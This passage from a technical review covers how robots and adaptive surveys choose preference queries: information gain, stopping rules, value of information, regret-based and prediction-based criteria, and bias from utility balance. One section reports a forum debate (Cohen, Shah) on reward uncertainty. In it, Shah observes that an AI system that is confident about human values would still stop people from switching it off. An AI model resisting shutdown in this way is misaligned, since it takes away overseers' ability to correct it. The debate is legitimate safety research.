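The journal paper adds a step to reduce the number of queries: the user demonstrates the task first. In simulations that used volume removal, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 queries as from 30 queries alone in Driver, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 in the Fetch task. More demonstrations didn't always help, and in the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the robot did worse with three than with one.

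Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that demonstrations should come before queries. A demonstration gives the robot the same information whether it comes before or after the queries, but seeing it first lets the robot choose better queries. This argument holds for a single query. For a longer series, they assume that queries chosen greedily after the demonstration provide at least as much total information as any other series, which greedy selection doesn't guarantee. In simulation, putting the demonstration first was consistently slightly better.

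Fifteen people tried a version with one demonstration and 15 queries, again chosen by volume removal, and compared it with a robot that learned from five demonstrations alone. They preferred the robot that asked queries and judged that it did the task better, but they did not find it significantly easier to train. Several complained about the wait, since the system took about 45 seconds to generate each query, a delay that counting only the number of answers leaves out.

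### Letting people answer "about equal"

When two motions seem equally good, a forced choice produces a random answer. Bıyık and colleagues therefore added a third answer, "About Equal", and a number δ for the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(picks A) × P(picks B)

When δ is zero, the user never gives the third answer and the model reduces to the standard one. The experiments set δ to 1. If two motions are equally good, the user then answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each motion 27% of the time. If A's reward is 2 higher, the user picks A 73% of the time, answers "About Equal" 22% of the time and picks B 5% of the time. If forced to choose, they would pick B 12% of the time.

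Allowing a third answer reduced wrong answers in simulation and sped up learning with both volume removal and information gain. It helped volume removal a great deal, because a pair of identical motions is no longer an optimal query when there are three possible answers. Learning was still faster with information gain.

An "About Equal" answer is also informative, since it counts against every candidate under which the motions differ greatly. Bıyık and colleagues tested this by having the robot discard such answers. It then learned more slowly in Driver, Tosser and the Fetch task, and about as fast as before in the abstract one. They also gave each simulated user a different δ, between 0 and 2, which the robot had to learn along with the weights. Offering the third answer still worked better than forcing a choice. The real participants never had the option, so these results don't show how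 people would use it, and some might press "About Equal" to avoid thinking.

### When to stop asking

Each query takes some of the user's time or effort, and later queries usually teach the robot less. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's information gain and have the robot stop when every query's penalty exceeds its gain. The penalty can reflect the time an answer takes or how many similar queries the user has already seen. One experiment used a lower penalty for pairs of motions that differed mainly in a single feature, on the theory that people find those easier to interpret, while another used the same penalty for every query. The simulated robots stopped close to the best moment in all four tasks.

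The researchers also give a proof that this is the optimal time to stop, but it has the same gap as their greedy guarantee, because a surprising answer can make the next query more valuable.

The coffee robot is a counterexample. Suppose it is again 90% sure that its user is cautious, and that each query carries a penalty of 0.13 bits. The best query gains 0.12 bits, so under the rule the robot stops. If it asks anyway, it loses about 0.01 bits on that query. But 18% of the time it gets the surprising answer, and a second query then gains 0.29 bits, or 0.16 after the penalty. Asking once, and again only after a surprising answer, therefore comes out about 0.02 bits ahead of stopping on average. The loss from stopping is tiny here, and the rule is still a sensible shortcut, but it can make the robot stop too early when it is confident and wrong.

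Setting the cost is harder than applying the rule. Few designers could say how many bits of information would justify taking ten seconds of someone's time. In the simulations, the researchers tuned the cost by checking when learning had levelled off. They could do this because they knew the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody knows for a real user.

### Uncertainty that no query can reduce

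A robot may stop asking questions because it has learned what its user wants, or because it has run out of queries that could teach it. Michael Cohen's short forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, from about 2019, explains why the difference matters. Cohen argues that uncertainty about what people want is not enough to make an AI system cautious, though many people who work on AI safety find it intuitive that it would be. If the system expects no future observation to change its belief, it will act as though it were certain that the correct reward function is the probability-weighted average of all the candidates.

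Suppose the coffee robot assigns 50% probability to its user being cautious and 50% to the user being hurried, and has no way to learn more. Motion A is better by 2 for a cautious user and worse by 1 for a hurried one, so on average it is better by 0.5. The robot will use motion A every time, just as it would for a user known to prefer A slightly, so its one bit of uncertainty has no effect on what it does. Cohen suggests that the intuition is really about expected information gain, because a system has a reason to hold back only while it expects to learn something.

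Cohen added that this gain goes to zero "pretty fast". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the theorem Cohen cited covers only the limit, not how fast the gain approaches it. Cohen conceded this. He believed that the total gain is finite, and inferred that the gain at time t must shrink faster than 1/t. The premise is plausible, since a robot that starts with one bit of uncertainty can't expect to gain more than one bit in total. But the inference fails if the gain arrives in rare bursts.

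Shah agreed with the main point. He wrote that he talks about uncertainty because that is what changes in the code, where a distribution over reward functions replaces a single one. He had two other worries about relying on uncertainty. It is hard to build a set of candidate reward functions that is sure to include the true one, and the answer model is the designer's choice rather than a fact about the world, so nobody can guarantee that the system interprets its evidence correctly. He thought that if both problems disappeared, the system would do what people want, even though it would stop them from switching it off. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed to two earlier attempts to base safety on this kind of uncertainty and said they hadn't looked promising.

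Cohen concluded from the exchange that the system must also have a good grasp of what people want by the time the gain runs out. Shah thought requiring optimal behaviour would be too strict, since a household robot doesn't need the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

One reader of *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* asked why an uncertain system would be cautious unless its designers had also given it the goal of discovering its true reward function. Another answered that it doesn't need this separate goal, because finding out which reward function it will be scored on helps it score well. This gives the system a reason to ask questions, but only while the answers help its score more than asking hurts it.

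Shah's two worries apply to the stopping rule. If the user's real concern is the laptop on the table and no candidate reward function includes it, the expected information gain can still fall to zero, and the robot then stops asking questions and keeps the wrong reward function.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

Users want to know whether the robot has understood them, and its queries are often the only evidence they see. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot putting away dishes. It has already learned to stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. The most informative query shows one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays too high to stack them. The user sees the second motion and concludes that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

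The robot could instead choose a query purely to show the user what it has learned. Both motions would stack the dishes, one moving from low to high and the other from high to low. The user could then see that only height is in doubt. But the average height is the same in both motions, so the robot learns nothing from the answer. A good compromise is for both motions to stack the dishes, with one carrying them low throughout and the other carrying them high at first.

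To find such compromises, Habibian and colleagues model the user's guess about the robot. They summarise what the robot has learned by the motions it would now perform, recording the average of each feature and how much it varies. They assume that users expect queries to match this summary, so a feature that differs between the two motions looks uncertain and one that stays the same looks settled. The robot then selects the query with the highest value of

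information gain + λ × (probability the user gives to the robot's true state of learning)

where λ sets the balance. As the robot learns, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second takes over, so the queries gradually turn into demonstrations of what it knows.

They first tested the model of the user in an online survey. Fifty people watched sets of three queries, chosen only to be revealing, and rated how well the robot understood each of three preferences. Participants gave significantly lower ratings to the preferences the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001).

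In simulations with 100 users, queries chosen only for information gain revealed no more to the user about the robot's learning than random queries did. The robot learned no faster from queries chosen only to reveal its learning than from random ones. The combined rule did well on both measures, but the simulated users interpreted queries exactly as the robot assumed.

These simulations also compare information gain with random selection, which the 2019 user study did not. The robot learned faster with information gain than with random queries, but the information gain queries started easy and became harder as the session went on, while the random ones stayed fairly easy. This is probably because once the robot has learned a person's main preferences, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about small differences, which people find hard to judge.

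Ten people then taught a Fetch robot to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, answering eight queries per task under each rule. They rated the combined rule's queries as easier, more revealing and better focused (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of the behaviour the robot finally learned did not differ significantly between the rules (p = 0.233), but a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference.

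A second study, with ten new participants, looked at what users did with this knowledge. In the sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve queries chosen by information gain, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences, even the two it had learned. With the combined rule, they recognised that it had learned those two but not which cup to pick up.

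In the stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was typically ready after two to four queries. When it chose queries by information gain, participants never trusted it enough to stop early, so they answered all twelve. With the combined rule, they stopped after about six. One participant changed their mind several times about what they wanted, so it is unclear when that robot was ready.

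These users spent more effort on the extra queries than efficient selection could have saved them. A robot that followed the 2019 stopping rule might have ended the session by itself, but Habibian and colleagues didn't test one, and its users would still have had no way to tell what it had learned. A simpler approach might be for the robot to state in words which preferences it is unsure about, and Habibian and colleagues mention language as a channel to explore. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in their journal paper that easy-to-answer queries may still mislead people about what the robot knows.

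Some participants were also unsure which part of a query to respond to. For example, one motion might get the height right but fail to stack the dishes, while the other did the reverse. The researchers had expected people to choose according to whichever mattered more to them. In a follow-up survey of 50 people, queries about several preferences at once were just as revealing as queries about one at a time, but those people only had to interpret the queries. Habibian and colleagues suspect that a robot can vary several things at once to show what it has learned, but should vary only one when it needs an answer.

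## A feeding robot that learns on one arm and works on another

A robot that feeds a patient has time for one more question. Question 1 is whether the patient wants the soup or the vegetables first. The robot assigns each a probability of 50%, and a wrong guess has a loss of 1 because it briefly annoys the patient. Question 2 is whether the spoon should stop at the lips or go into the mouth. The robot assigns a 90% probability to stopping at the lips, but a mistake either way has a loss of 100 because the patient could gag or get hot soup down their front. The patient answers either question correctly 95% of the time.

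Question 1 has the higher expected information gain. Both answers are equally likely, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The patient's errors account for h(0.05), or 0.286 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.71 bits. For question 2, the robot predicts the answer "lips" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The entropy of that prediction is 0.584 bits, and subtracting the same 0.286 leaves a gain of 0.30 bits.

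Counting the cost of mistakes reverses the order:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting without asking | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Expected cost of acting on the answer | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Value of information | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| Expected information gain | 0.71 bits | 0.30 bits |

The second row assumes that the robot does whatever the patient says. It should do so even after the surprising answer to question 2, which raises the probability of "mouth" from 10% to 68%. Question 2 is therefore worth eleven times as much as question 1, although its answer provides less than half the information. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so the information gain from question 2 would still be 0.30 bits however harmful a mistake with the spoon was.

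### Putting a price on an answer

The third row of the table is the *value of information*. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it for preference queries as

value = expected utility of the best decision after the answer − expected utility of the best decision now

where the first term is an average over the possible answers. An answer has value only if it could change what the system does.

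This quantity also makes it easier to decide when to stop, because it is in the units of the decision and there is no need to convert between bits and a person's time. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), which compares the two rules for recommender systems, suggests stopping once the value falls below the burden of the interaction.

The drawback is the computation, because the system has to find the best decision again after every possible answer to every query. There is a shortcut when the decision is only which option to give the person. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, score a pair by the expected utility of whichever option the person likes better. They prove that if people never err, asking about the pair with the highest score is the best possible choice for a system that looks one query ahead. If answers are noisy, this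 choice falls short of the best by at most a constant. A system using this rule has little reason to ask about two options that are both probably bad, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the person's tastes.

### Many reward functions, one behaviour

A feeding robot has to move a spoon repeatedly, rather than choose once from a few options, and it may not be the robot that asked the questions. Ellis and colleagues consider experimenters who have a Sawyer arm in their laboratory but need a reward function for a Jaco arm, a different make. They argue that information gain about the parameters of a reward function is often the wrong target in such cases, for three reasons.

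First, different parameters can lead to the same behaviour. If a robot can take only two routes, every set of weights that favours the left one sends it left, so learning which of those sets is correct doesn't change its route. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, measured this on the Driver task. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but when they computed how much worse each set's path was for the user, the results bunched around a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

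Second, some parameters matter only in a few situations. A weight that affects one motion in a thousand contributes as much to the entropy of the belief as a weight that affects every motion, so the rule gives equal value to learning either one.

Third, the motions available for queries may differ from those the robot will perform later. A question asked using the Sawyer can resolve uncertainty about Sawyer motions but have no bearing on what the Jaco should do, and information gain doesn't take the second arm into account.

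To use Ellis and colleagues' criterion, the designer first chooses a measure f(θ, θ′) of how well two reward functions agree in the respects that matter. The goal is to ask questions that bring the system's reward function into agreement with the person's. Because the person's reward function is unknown, the system treats each candidate in its belief as the possible truth and measures how well the other candidates agree with it. The best query is the one that maximizes the expected agreement between two candidates drawn at random from the resulting posterior.

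Computed directly, this would require new samples for each answer to each query. Bayes' rule avoids that by reweighting the samples the system already has:

score = Σ over answers y of { average of [P(y | θ) × P(y | θ′) × f(θ, θ′)] / P(y) }

The average runs over pairs drawn from the current belief, and P(y) is the system's predicted probability of answer y. The agreement f doesn't depend on the query, so the system can compute it once per pair and reuse it for every query in that round. It still has to average over pairs, so 100 samples give 10,000 terms per answer instead of 100.

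In the soup and spoon example, let f be minus the total loss from the matters on which two candidates differ. Before any question, two random candidates disagree about the soup half the time, with a loss of 1, and about the spoon 18% of the time, with a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 18.5. Asking about the soup lowers it to 18.1, and asking about the spoon lowers it to 7.6. The criterion therefore selects the spoon question, as value of information does.

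The formula gives information gain when f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of θ. Since f then doesn't depend on the second candidate, its average after an answer is minus the entropy of the posterior. Maximizing the score therefore means minimizing the expected entropy, which is the original rule. This f rewards the system for concentrating its belief, regardless of how the robot would use the spoon under each candidate. Ellis and colleagues concede that they stretch their notation slightly here, because this f changes with the data while an ordinary measure of agreement doesn't.

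The criterion measures whether the candidates agree with one another, but not whether they agree with the patient. Ellis and colleagues assume that some candidate predicts the person's answers about as well as the true reward function would. If every candidate leaves out something the patient cares about, as the coffee robot's candidates left out the laptop, they can agree perfectly and still be wrong about what the patient wants.

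### The tests, all with simulated answers

Ellis and colleagues compared their criterion with information gain in three settings, using up to three measures of agreement:

- *Log-likelihood* checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to comparisons of behaviour in the target setting.
- The *ρ-projection* turns each reward function into a set of probabilities for choosing among target behaviours and measures the distance between the two sets.
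- *EPIC distance* compares two reward functions after removing differences that could never change the best policy (the rule a robot follows for choosing its actions).

In the synthetic test, each behaviour had 15 features. In the source setting, where the system asked its questions, all of them followed a bell curve. In the target setting, ten of them were always very close to −1 or 1. The researchers simulated 50 people, each with a random set of weights. Both measures tested here, log-likelihood and the ρ-projection, gave significantly better results in the target setting than information gain, and each worked best when judged by its own standard.

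The researchers ran the feeding task in a simulator called Assistive Gym. The simulated patient wanted the spoon at one of 20 randomly chosen positions, and the reward was minus the distance between the end of the arm and that position. The questions were about motions of the Sawyer arm, and the researchers then scored the learned reward function on the Jaco. Over 100 runs, all three versions of the criterion beat information gain on all three measures. Information gain was inefficient even on this seemingly easy task, where the robot only has to find a point in space, which suggests that the mismatch between the arms matters a good deal.

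The third test moved from comments on r/askvet, a Reddit forum for questions to vets, to comments on r/askphilosophy. The idea was that people may find it easy to judge writing on one subject and hard or expensive to judge it on another. Each comment had scores for qualities such as irony, offensiveness, reading difficulty and relevance to the original post, and the reward was a weighted sum of these scores. The new criterion again did better than information gain. Surprisingly, its log-likelihood version also beat its ρ-projection version on the ρ-projection measure, except early on. Ellis and colleagues suspect that choosing one query at a time may be the cause.

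All the answers to these queries were simulated. The Reddit comments came from a dataset of real preferences, but the standard answer model generated the answers, using 50 random sets of weights. The researchers set the model's rationality coefficient so that about 95% of answers matched the underlying reward, which is probably much more reliable than most real people would be. Each simulated person also had the same reward function in both settings. A real patient might accept a fast approach from one arm and find it alarming from another, and a real reader may judge writing about a sick cat by different standards than writing about Kant.

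The comparison is also uneven, because only the new criterion could use behaviours from the target setting. The researchers then scored both methods on the measures that the new one maximizes. Some of the improvement must come from knowing where the robot will work. The results are still useful, because designers often know this and information gain gives them no way to use it.

### Asking about paths, policies or predictions

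Wilde and colleagues had earlier proposed a more direct remedy based on *regret*, which is how much worse off the user would be if the robot chose the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot chooses path P, but the user's true weights make Q the best path. If P scores 12 under those weights and Q scores 10, where lower is better, the regret is 12/10, or 1.2. The robot considers pairs of candidate weights, finds the best path for each, and adds the regret of choosing P when Q is right to the regret of choosing Q when P is right. It multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both candidates, so that large but very unlikely regrets count for less, and shows the user the pair of paths with the highest result.

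They compared this rule with information gain over ten queries, again with simulated users. On Driver, information gain found more accurate weights, but the two rules produced about equally good final paths. On a version of Driver with more features, the maximum-regret rule brought the error in the path close to zero in three quarters of the runs by the eighth query. With information gain, the median error was still about 5% after ten queries, and a quarter of the runs had much larger errors.

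The gap was widest for a mobile robot crossing a site with 18 areas that a user might want it to seek out or avoid. It had to learn 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time. Under the maximum-regret rule, the robot found the best path in nearly every run within five queries, while its average error under information gain was still about 15% after eight. It learned the weights equally badly under both rules. Five bits are enough to pick one path from the 32 or fewer candidates for a given journey, but no finite number of bits can specify 19 continuous weights exactly.

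These results are a reason to be cautious about the older simulations in *Asking Easy Questions*, which measured learning by the weights rather than by the resulting behaviour.

Maximum regret also produced easier queries, though it does not account for the user's uncertainty in choosing them. On Driver, simulated users gave the right answer 94% of the time, compared with 84% under information gain. This makes sense because two paths with high regret differ a lot in how much the user likes them. Wilde and colleagues did not run a user study. Their method also needs the best path for every candidate set of weights, which can be hard to compute for anything more complicated than a route.

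In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) still choose queries by information gain, but they measure the information gained about which behavior is best. In their example, a robot can take only four steps through a small maze to collect food, and it can ask how much its user likes each of four items. Both routes that might be best pass the cherry, and neither reaches the pear. The robot therefore needs only two queries, one about the apple on one route and one about the corn on the other. A system that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four items.

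The method works in three steps:

1. Draw reward functions from the belief and find the best policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query with the highest information gain about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues reject the seemingly more natural approach of seeking information about which policy is best, because the system would have to track a probability for every possible policy and would waste queries deciding between policies that are almost equally good.

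They tested the method on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of movement. After 20 queries, the regret (here the total reward lost, compared with the best policy) was:

| Rule | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information gain about the policy difference | 2.4 | 2.2 |

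Ordinary information gain was no better than choosing at random, because it spread its queries along the whole corridor. The new method's queries first covered the area near the start, then moved further along as the robot learned to walk. But each run took about 40 hours, an average of two hours per query, compared with two or three hours in total for the other rules. Finding new policies less often cut the time to 10 or 20 hours but removed much of the benefit. On a set of standard walking and balancing tasks with neural networks, the method was better on average but did worse than random selection on a few.

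Policies are an awkward target for a system that must judge many different things, such as a reward model for text. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) instead seek information about predictions, developing an idea that Kirsch and colleagues had revived from MacKay. Applied to preferences, their *expected predictive information gain* measures how much the answer to one query is expected to reveal about the answer to another, drawn at random from those the system will face later.

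They prove that the first kind of information can grow without limit while the second goes to zero. Their example is a Gaussian process that needs to predict values only between 0 and 1, but is measured at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, there are more measurements, each adding information about the function, and the total information goes to infinity. But the measurements also get further from the interval between 0 and 1, and the information about the function there goes to zero.

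This also happens in practice. In a simple classification task with 100,000 unlabelled points to choose from, BALD (information gain about the parameters) did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing points at the extreme edges. Larger collections made it worse because they contain more unusual points. The prediction-based rule had its clearest advantage in a test where the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the system could also request labels for the other eight digits. This rule compares each query with a sample of future ones, so using 100 future queries takes about 100 times as much computation.

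These were classification tasks, but *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure in preference learning. In its main simulation, random selection needed 958 queries to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, information gain needed 563, and a rule that concentrates on unresolved boundaries between preferences needed 413. As the number of dimensions rose, information gain eventually needed more queries than random selection. The paper's explanation is that the rule favors questions on which the candidates disagree, and they disagree most in regions with hardly any data, where they are all extrapolating.

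Bickford Smith and colleagues offer a reason the problem often goes unnoticed. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, learning more about the weights usually improves every prediction. This fits results on the plain Driver task, where Wilde and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues each found little difference between their own rules and information gain.

### Questions that people cannot answer

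A system that looks for disagreement can also end up asking about things no one has ever seen. The best-known case is a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang used human answers to train a program to recognize handwritten characters. The program constructed its own images instead of picking from real examples. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that many of these images contained no recognizable symbol, only artificial hybrids of characters.

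*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes the method in more detail. It starts with images of two digits, say a 5 and a 7, and gradually blends one into the other. The quickest way to find where the image stops being a 5 is to ask about the middle blend, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If the person never errs, each answer yields a full bit of information. Baum and Lang expected people to make many errors if the blends were flashed up one at a time, so they let people scan through the images with a mouse and click on one "right at the edge of recognizability".

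This approach did worse than three standard methods that learned from additional real digits, and worse than a baseline that drew the boundary exactly halfway between the two starting images without asking people anything. Only a randomly tilted boundary did worse. Baum and Lang concluded that the task was beyond human competence. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) add that people are generally inconsistent about where the exact boundary of a concept lies.

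Bary thinks researchers overgeneralized when they concluded from this that computer-generated questions are useless. Finding the edge of a digit is an unusually unnatural task, and the program did not use the extra real examples available to it. That seems right. *Thinking Outside the Pool* (2019) describes a system that generated pairs of images for people to compare, and annotators rejected only 17% of them as illegible.

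An accurate model of how people answer would have helped, but it would need to predict that a blend of a 5 and a 7 confuses people. A robot that builds queries from random motions runs a similar risk. It may compare two ways of driving that no driver has seen, find that the candidates rank them very differently, and treat the passenger's confused choice as strong evidence.

Angluin and colleagues propose letting people answer "I don't know". Bary studies systems that may ask only about small changes to real examples. The most common remedy is to choose queries from a collection of real examples. This rules out artificial hybrids but not odd real examples, which are what BALD selected from its 100,000 points.

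### When nobody knows what the answers are for

Every remedy so far needs an input that information gain doesn't: a list of costs, a set of target behaviours, a particular maze or a sample of future queries. In some projects this input is easy to provide. The 2026 system in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, which learns how clinicians weigh treatment outcomes, seeks information about a treatment's average effect on the patients it is meant for. Such an input is harder to provide for a household robot, which may work for years in rooms its designer never sees.

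Learning only what matters today can leave a robot unprepared when its environment changes. Suppose the owner of Lindner and colleagues' food robot knocks down a wall, and the robot can now reach the pear. Its two efficient queries taught it nothing about how much its user likes pears, which it would have learned by asking about all four items. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward function that generalizes. Wilde and colleagues found the same limit with their mobile robot, where learning a good path between one pair of places did not ensure a good path between another pair. Being able to reuse what the robot has learned is also one of the main reasons to learn a reward function rather than a policy.

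Value of information has a further weakness when the system looks only one query ahead. Suppose the feeding robot is 99% sure, rather than 90%, that the spoon should stop at the lips. If the patient says "mouth", the probability of "mouth" rises only to 16%, and the robot still stops at the lips. No single answer can change what the robot does, so the value of asking is zero and it never asks. Yet two separate questions with independent errors would have a combined value of 0.66, more than the question about the soup. The first of them has an expected information gain of 0.04 bits, so a robot using information gain would ask it once it had settled more uncertain matters. Greedy value of information also did worse than random selection in Golovin and colleagues' lottery experiment.

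These are good reasons to use information gain about the parameters when nobody knows how the system will be used, especially if there are only a few parameters and all of them affect behaviour. They are weaker for a neural network with millions of parameters, most of which mean nothing on their own. Designers also usually know something about how people will use a system. Lindner and colleagues suggest aiming for a reward function that leads to good policies across a range of environments instead of one. Bickford Smith and colleagues tried using the pool of unlabelled examples as a stand-in for future cases. In their tests with handwritten digits, the prediction-based rule still performed well, even when most of the pool was digits irrelevant to the task.

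## Product surveys that adapt to each respondent

A company designing a laptop bag needs to know whether buyers would pay extra for a handle or a mesh pocket. Market researchers find out with *conjoint analysis*. They describe possible bags by their features, ask people to compare them, and infer how much each feature adds to a bag's value. They usually model that value as a weighted sum of the features, the same form as many robots' reward functions.

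Price is one of the features, so researchers can convert the other weights into money. Suppose a price cut from $100 to $70 has a weight of 20 and a handle has a weight of 10. The handle is then worth $15, half of the $30 price cut.

Some surveys ask people which product they would choose, and others ask them to rate how strongly they prefer one product to the other. Economists call the first kind discrete choice experiments. These began as a way to measure demand for products not yet on sale, according to *Discrete choice experiments*, an overview of how to construct them.

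Adaptive surveys are much older than the robots in the earlier sections. Sawtooth Software's Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA) dates from the late 1970s, when it ran on an Apple II, and it still accounted for 37% of the company's sales in 2001. ACA first asks people directly how much they value each feature. It then shows pairs of products, asks for a rating of each pair, and updates its estimate of each feature's weight after every answer. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that the way ACA chooses pairs distorts the estimated weights.

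### Asking about products that seem equal

ACA chooses pairs by *utility balance*, matching products that are as close as possible in estimated value. The reasoning is that if someone's earlier answers already suggest they will love one bag and hate the other, their next answer will probably just confirm it. Some researchers also thought that people would find close comparisons more interesting and answer them more carefully.

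Expected information gain, like utility balance, avoids questions with predictable answers. But it also accounts for how random a person's answer would be even if their preferences were known, which utility balance and volume removal do not.

Suppose a survey's best estimate is that someone values a handle and a mesh pocket equally, and it asks them to choose between a bag with only a handle and a bag with only a pocket. If both weights are known exactly, the two answers are equally likely and the expected information gain is zero. If the person is known to prefer one feature by a margin of 3, but each is equally likely to be the preferred one, the gain is 0.72 bits (with the rationality coefficient at 1). Utility balance uses only the best estimate of the weights, so it gives the question the same score in both cases.

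*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) describes a method that fixes much of this. It tracks the region of weights that fit the answers so far, and looks for a question that cuts this region through its centre and across its longest axis. Cutting through the centre gives utility balance, and cutting across the longest axis directs the question to where the uncertainty is greatest. Canal and colleagues' shortcut for information gain works in nearly the same way.

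Even for choices, perfect balance is not quite the best target. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* measures the information in a choice by adding up, over the features,

d² × P × (1 − P)

where d is the difference between the two products on that feature and P is the probability of choosing the first product. The factor P × (1 − P) is largest at perfect balance, but d² is larger when the products differ more. Two identical bags are perfectly balanced and have a d of zero. With a single feature of weight 1, the best difference is about 2.4, and people then pick the better product 92% of the time. Products with many features allow more balance, because a large advantage on one feature can offset a large disadvantage on another.

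Ratings are a different matter. If a rating equals the true difference in value plus bell-shaped noise of variance s², and the system's belief about that difference is also bell-shaped with variance v, then

gain = ½ log₂(1 + v / s²)

The predicted rating doesn't appear in this formula. A pair with an expected difference of 50 is as informative as a pair with an expected difference of zero, provided the system is equally uncertain about both. Maximising information gain therefore gives no reason to balance the rating questions, although ACA balanced them for decades.

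### How balancing inflates small weights

Hauser and Toubia begin with a product that has two features. Suppose a handle on a bag is worth $18 to someone and a logo $10, and the survey asks for ratings in dollars. The most balanced first question is how much more they would pay for a bag with a handle than for one with a logo. The true answer is $8, but people make errors, so suppose the respondent's answer is equally likely to be $12 too high or $12 too low.

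1. If the answer is $20, the logo seems to be the less valuable feature. The most balanced next question is therefore about a bag with a logo and a bag without one. The answer averages $10, which is correct, but the survey adds the mistaken $20 and concludes that the handle is worth $30.
2. If the answer is −$4, the handle seems less valuable, so the survey asks about the handle. The answer averages $18, also correct, and the survey concludes that the logo is worth $22.

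Averaged over the two cases, the estimates are $24 for the handle and $16 for the logo. Both are $6 too high, which is 33% of the handle's value but 60% of the logo's. The errors in the first answer average out to zero, but the survey's choice of the next question turns each of them into an overestimate. (One sentence in the appendix states that the larger weight has the larger relative bias, but the algebra above it shows the opposite.)

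In a longer survey, ACA may have more than a thousand possible questions and picks the one with the smallest predicted difference between products. Some of these predictions are small because the products are close, and others because earlier errors hide a difference. The true difference therefore tends to be larger than predicted, and the survey usually raises its weights to correct for this. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. They have no general proof for longer surveys and rely on simulations.

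Their main example has ten features with true weights of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. They simulated 1,000 people who shared these weights and answered 20 questions each, with unbiased errors. Four of the features show the pattern:

| Feature | True weight | Estimated weight | Inflation | True worth | Estimated worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 18% | $15 | $15 |
| $30 price cut | 20 | 23.6 | 18% | $30 | $30 |
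| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | 11% | $75 | $70 |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | 12% | $150 | $142 |

Every estimated weight is too high, yet the survey undervalues the expensive features. It measures their worth against the price cut, whose weight is heavily inflated because it is small. If the boot cost $145 to make, the true weights would justify including it, but the estimated weights would not.

Hauser and Toubia checked the explanation in several ways. In another set of simulations, the bias was 4.21 points with utility balance and an insignificant 0.11 without it. When they kept the questions that ACA had chosen but drew new errors for the answers, the bias disappeared. The bias therefore came from using the same errors both to choose questions and to estimate weights, not from the questions themselves. It grew over roughly the first 20 questions, so a researcher might mistake it for a real change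 in what the person wants.

Balance also wastes answers when people give ratings. If every pair were perfectly balanced, every true difference would be zero, and doubling all the weights would fit the answers equally well, so the answers could not be used to estimate how large the weights are. ACA's pairs are not perfectly balanced, but in simulation they were still 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set of questions.

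Real respondents showed no sign of answering more carefully when questions were balanced. In an earlier study of laptop bags, 80 people answered questions chosen by ACA and 88 answered a fixed set. Hauser and Toubia estimated that response errors were 16% larger with ACA's questions (p < 0.01). The weights were also 42% higher on average, and a handle appeared to be worth $28 instead of $16, enough to change the decision about a handle priced at $20. The bias in the simulations was much smaller, so something else must have contributed. The two groups may have differed, and people may use the whole rating scale even when every pair is close.

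These results are for surveys that ask for ratings. When Hauser and Toubia simulated an adaptive survey in which people chose between products, they found no significant relative bias and a 3% gain in efficiency. So the inflation of small weights in rating surveys is not a reason to expect the same problem in robots that ask people which of two motions is better.

### Can the analysis ignore how the questions were chosen?

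Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply that a Bayesian analysis can ignore how the survey chose its questions, once the data are in. They appeal to the *likelihood principle*, which holds that everything the data reveal about the weights is in the likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible set of weights. For two questions q₁ and q₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, that probability is

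P(q₁) × P(y₁ | q₁, θ) × P(q₂ | q₁, y₁) × P(y₂ | q₂, θ)

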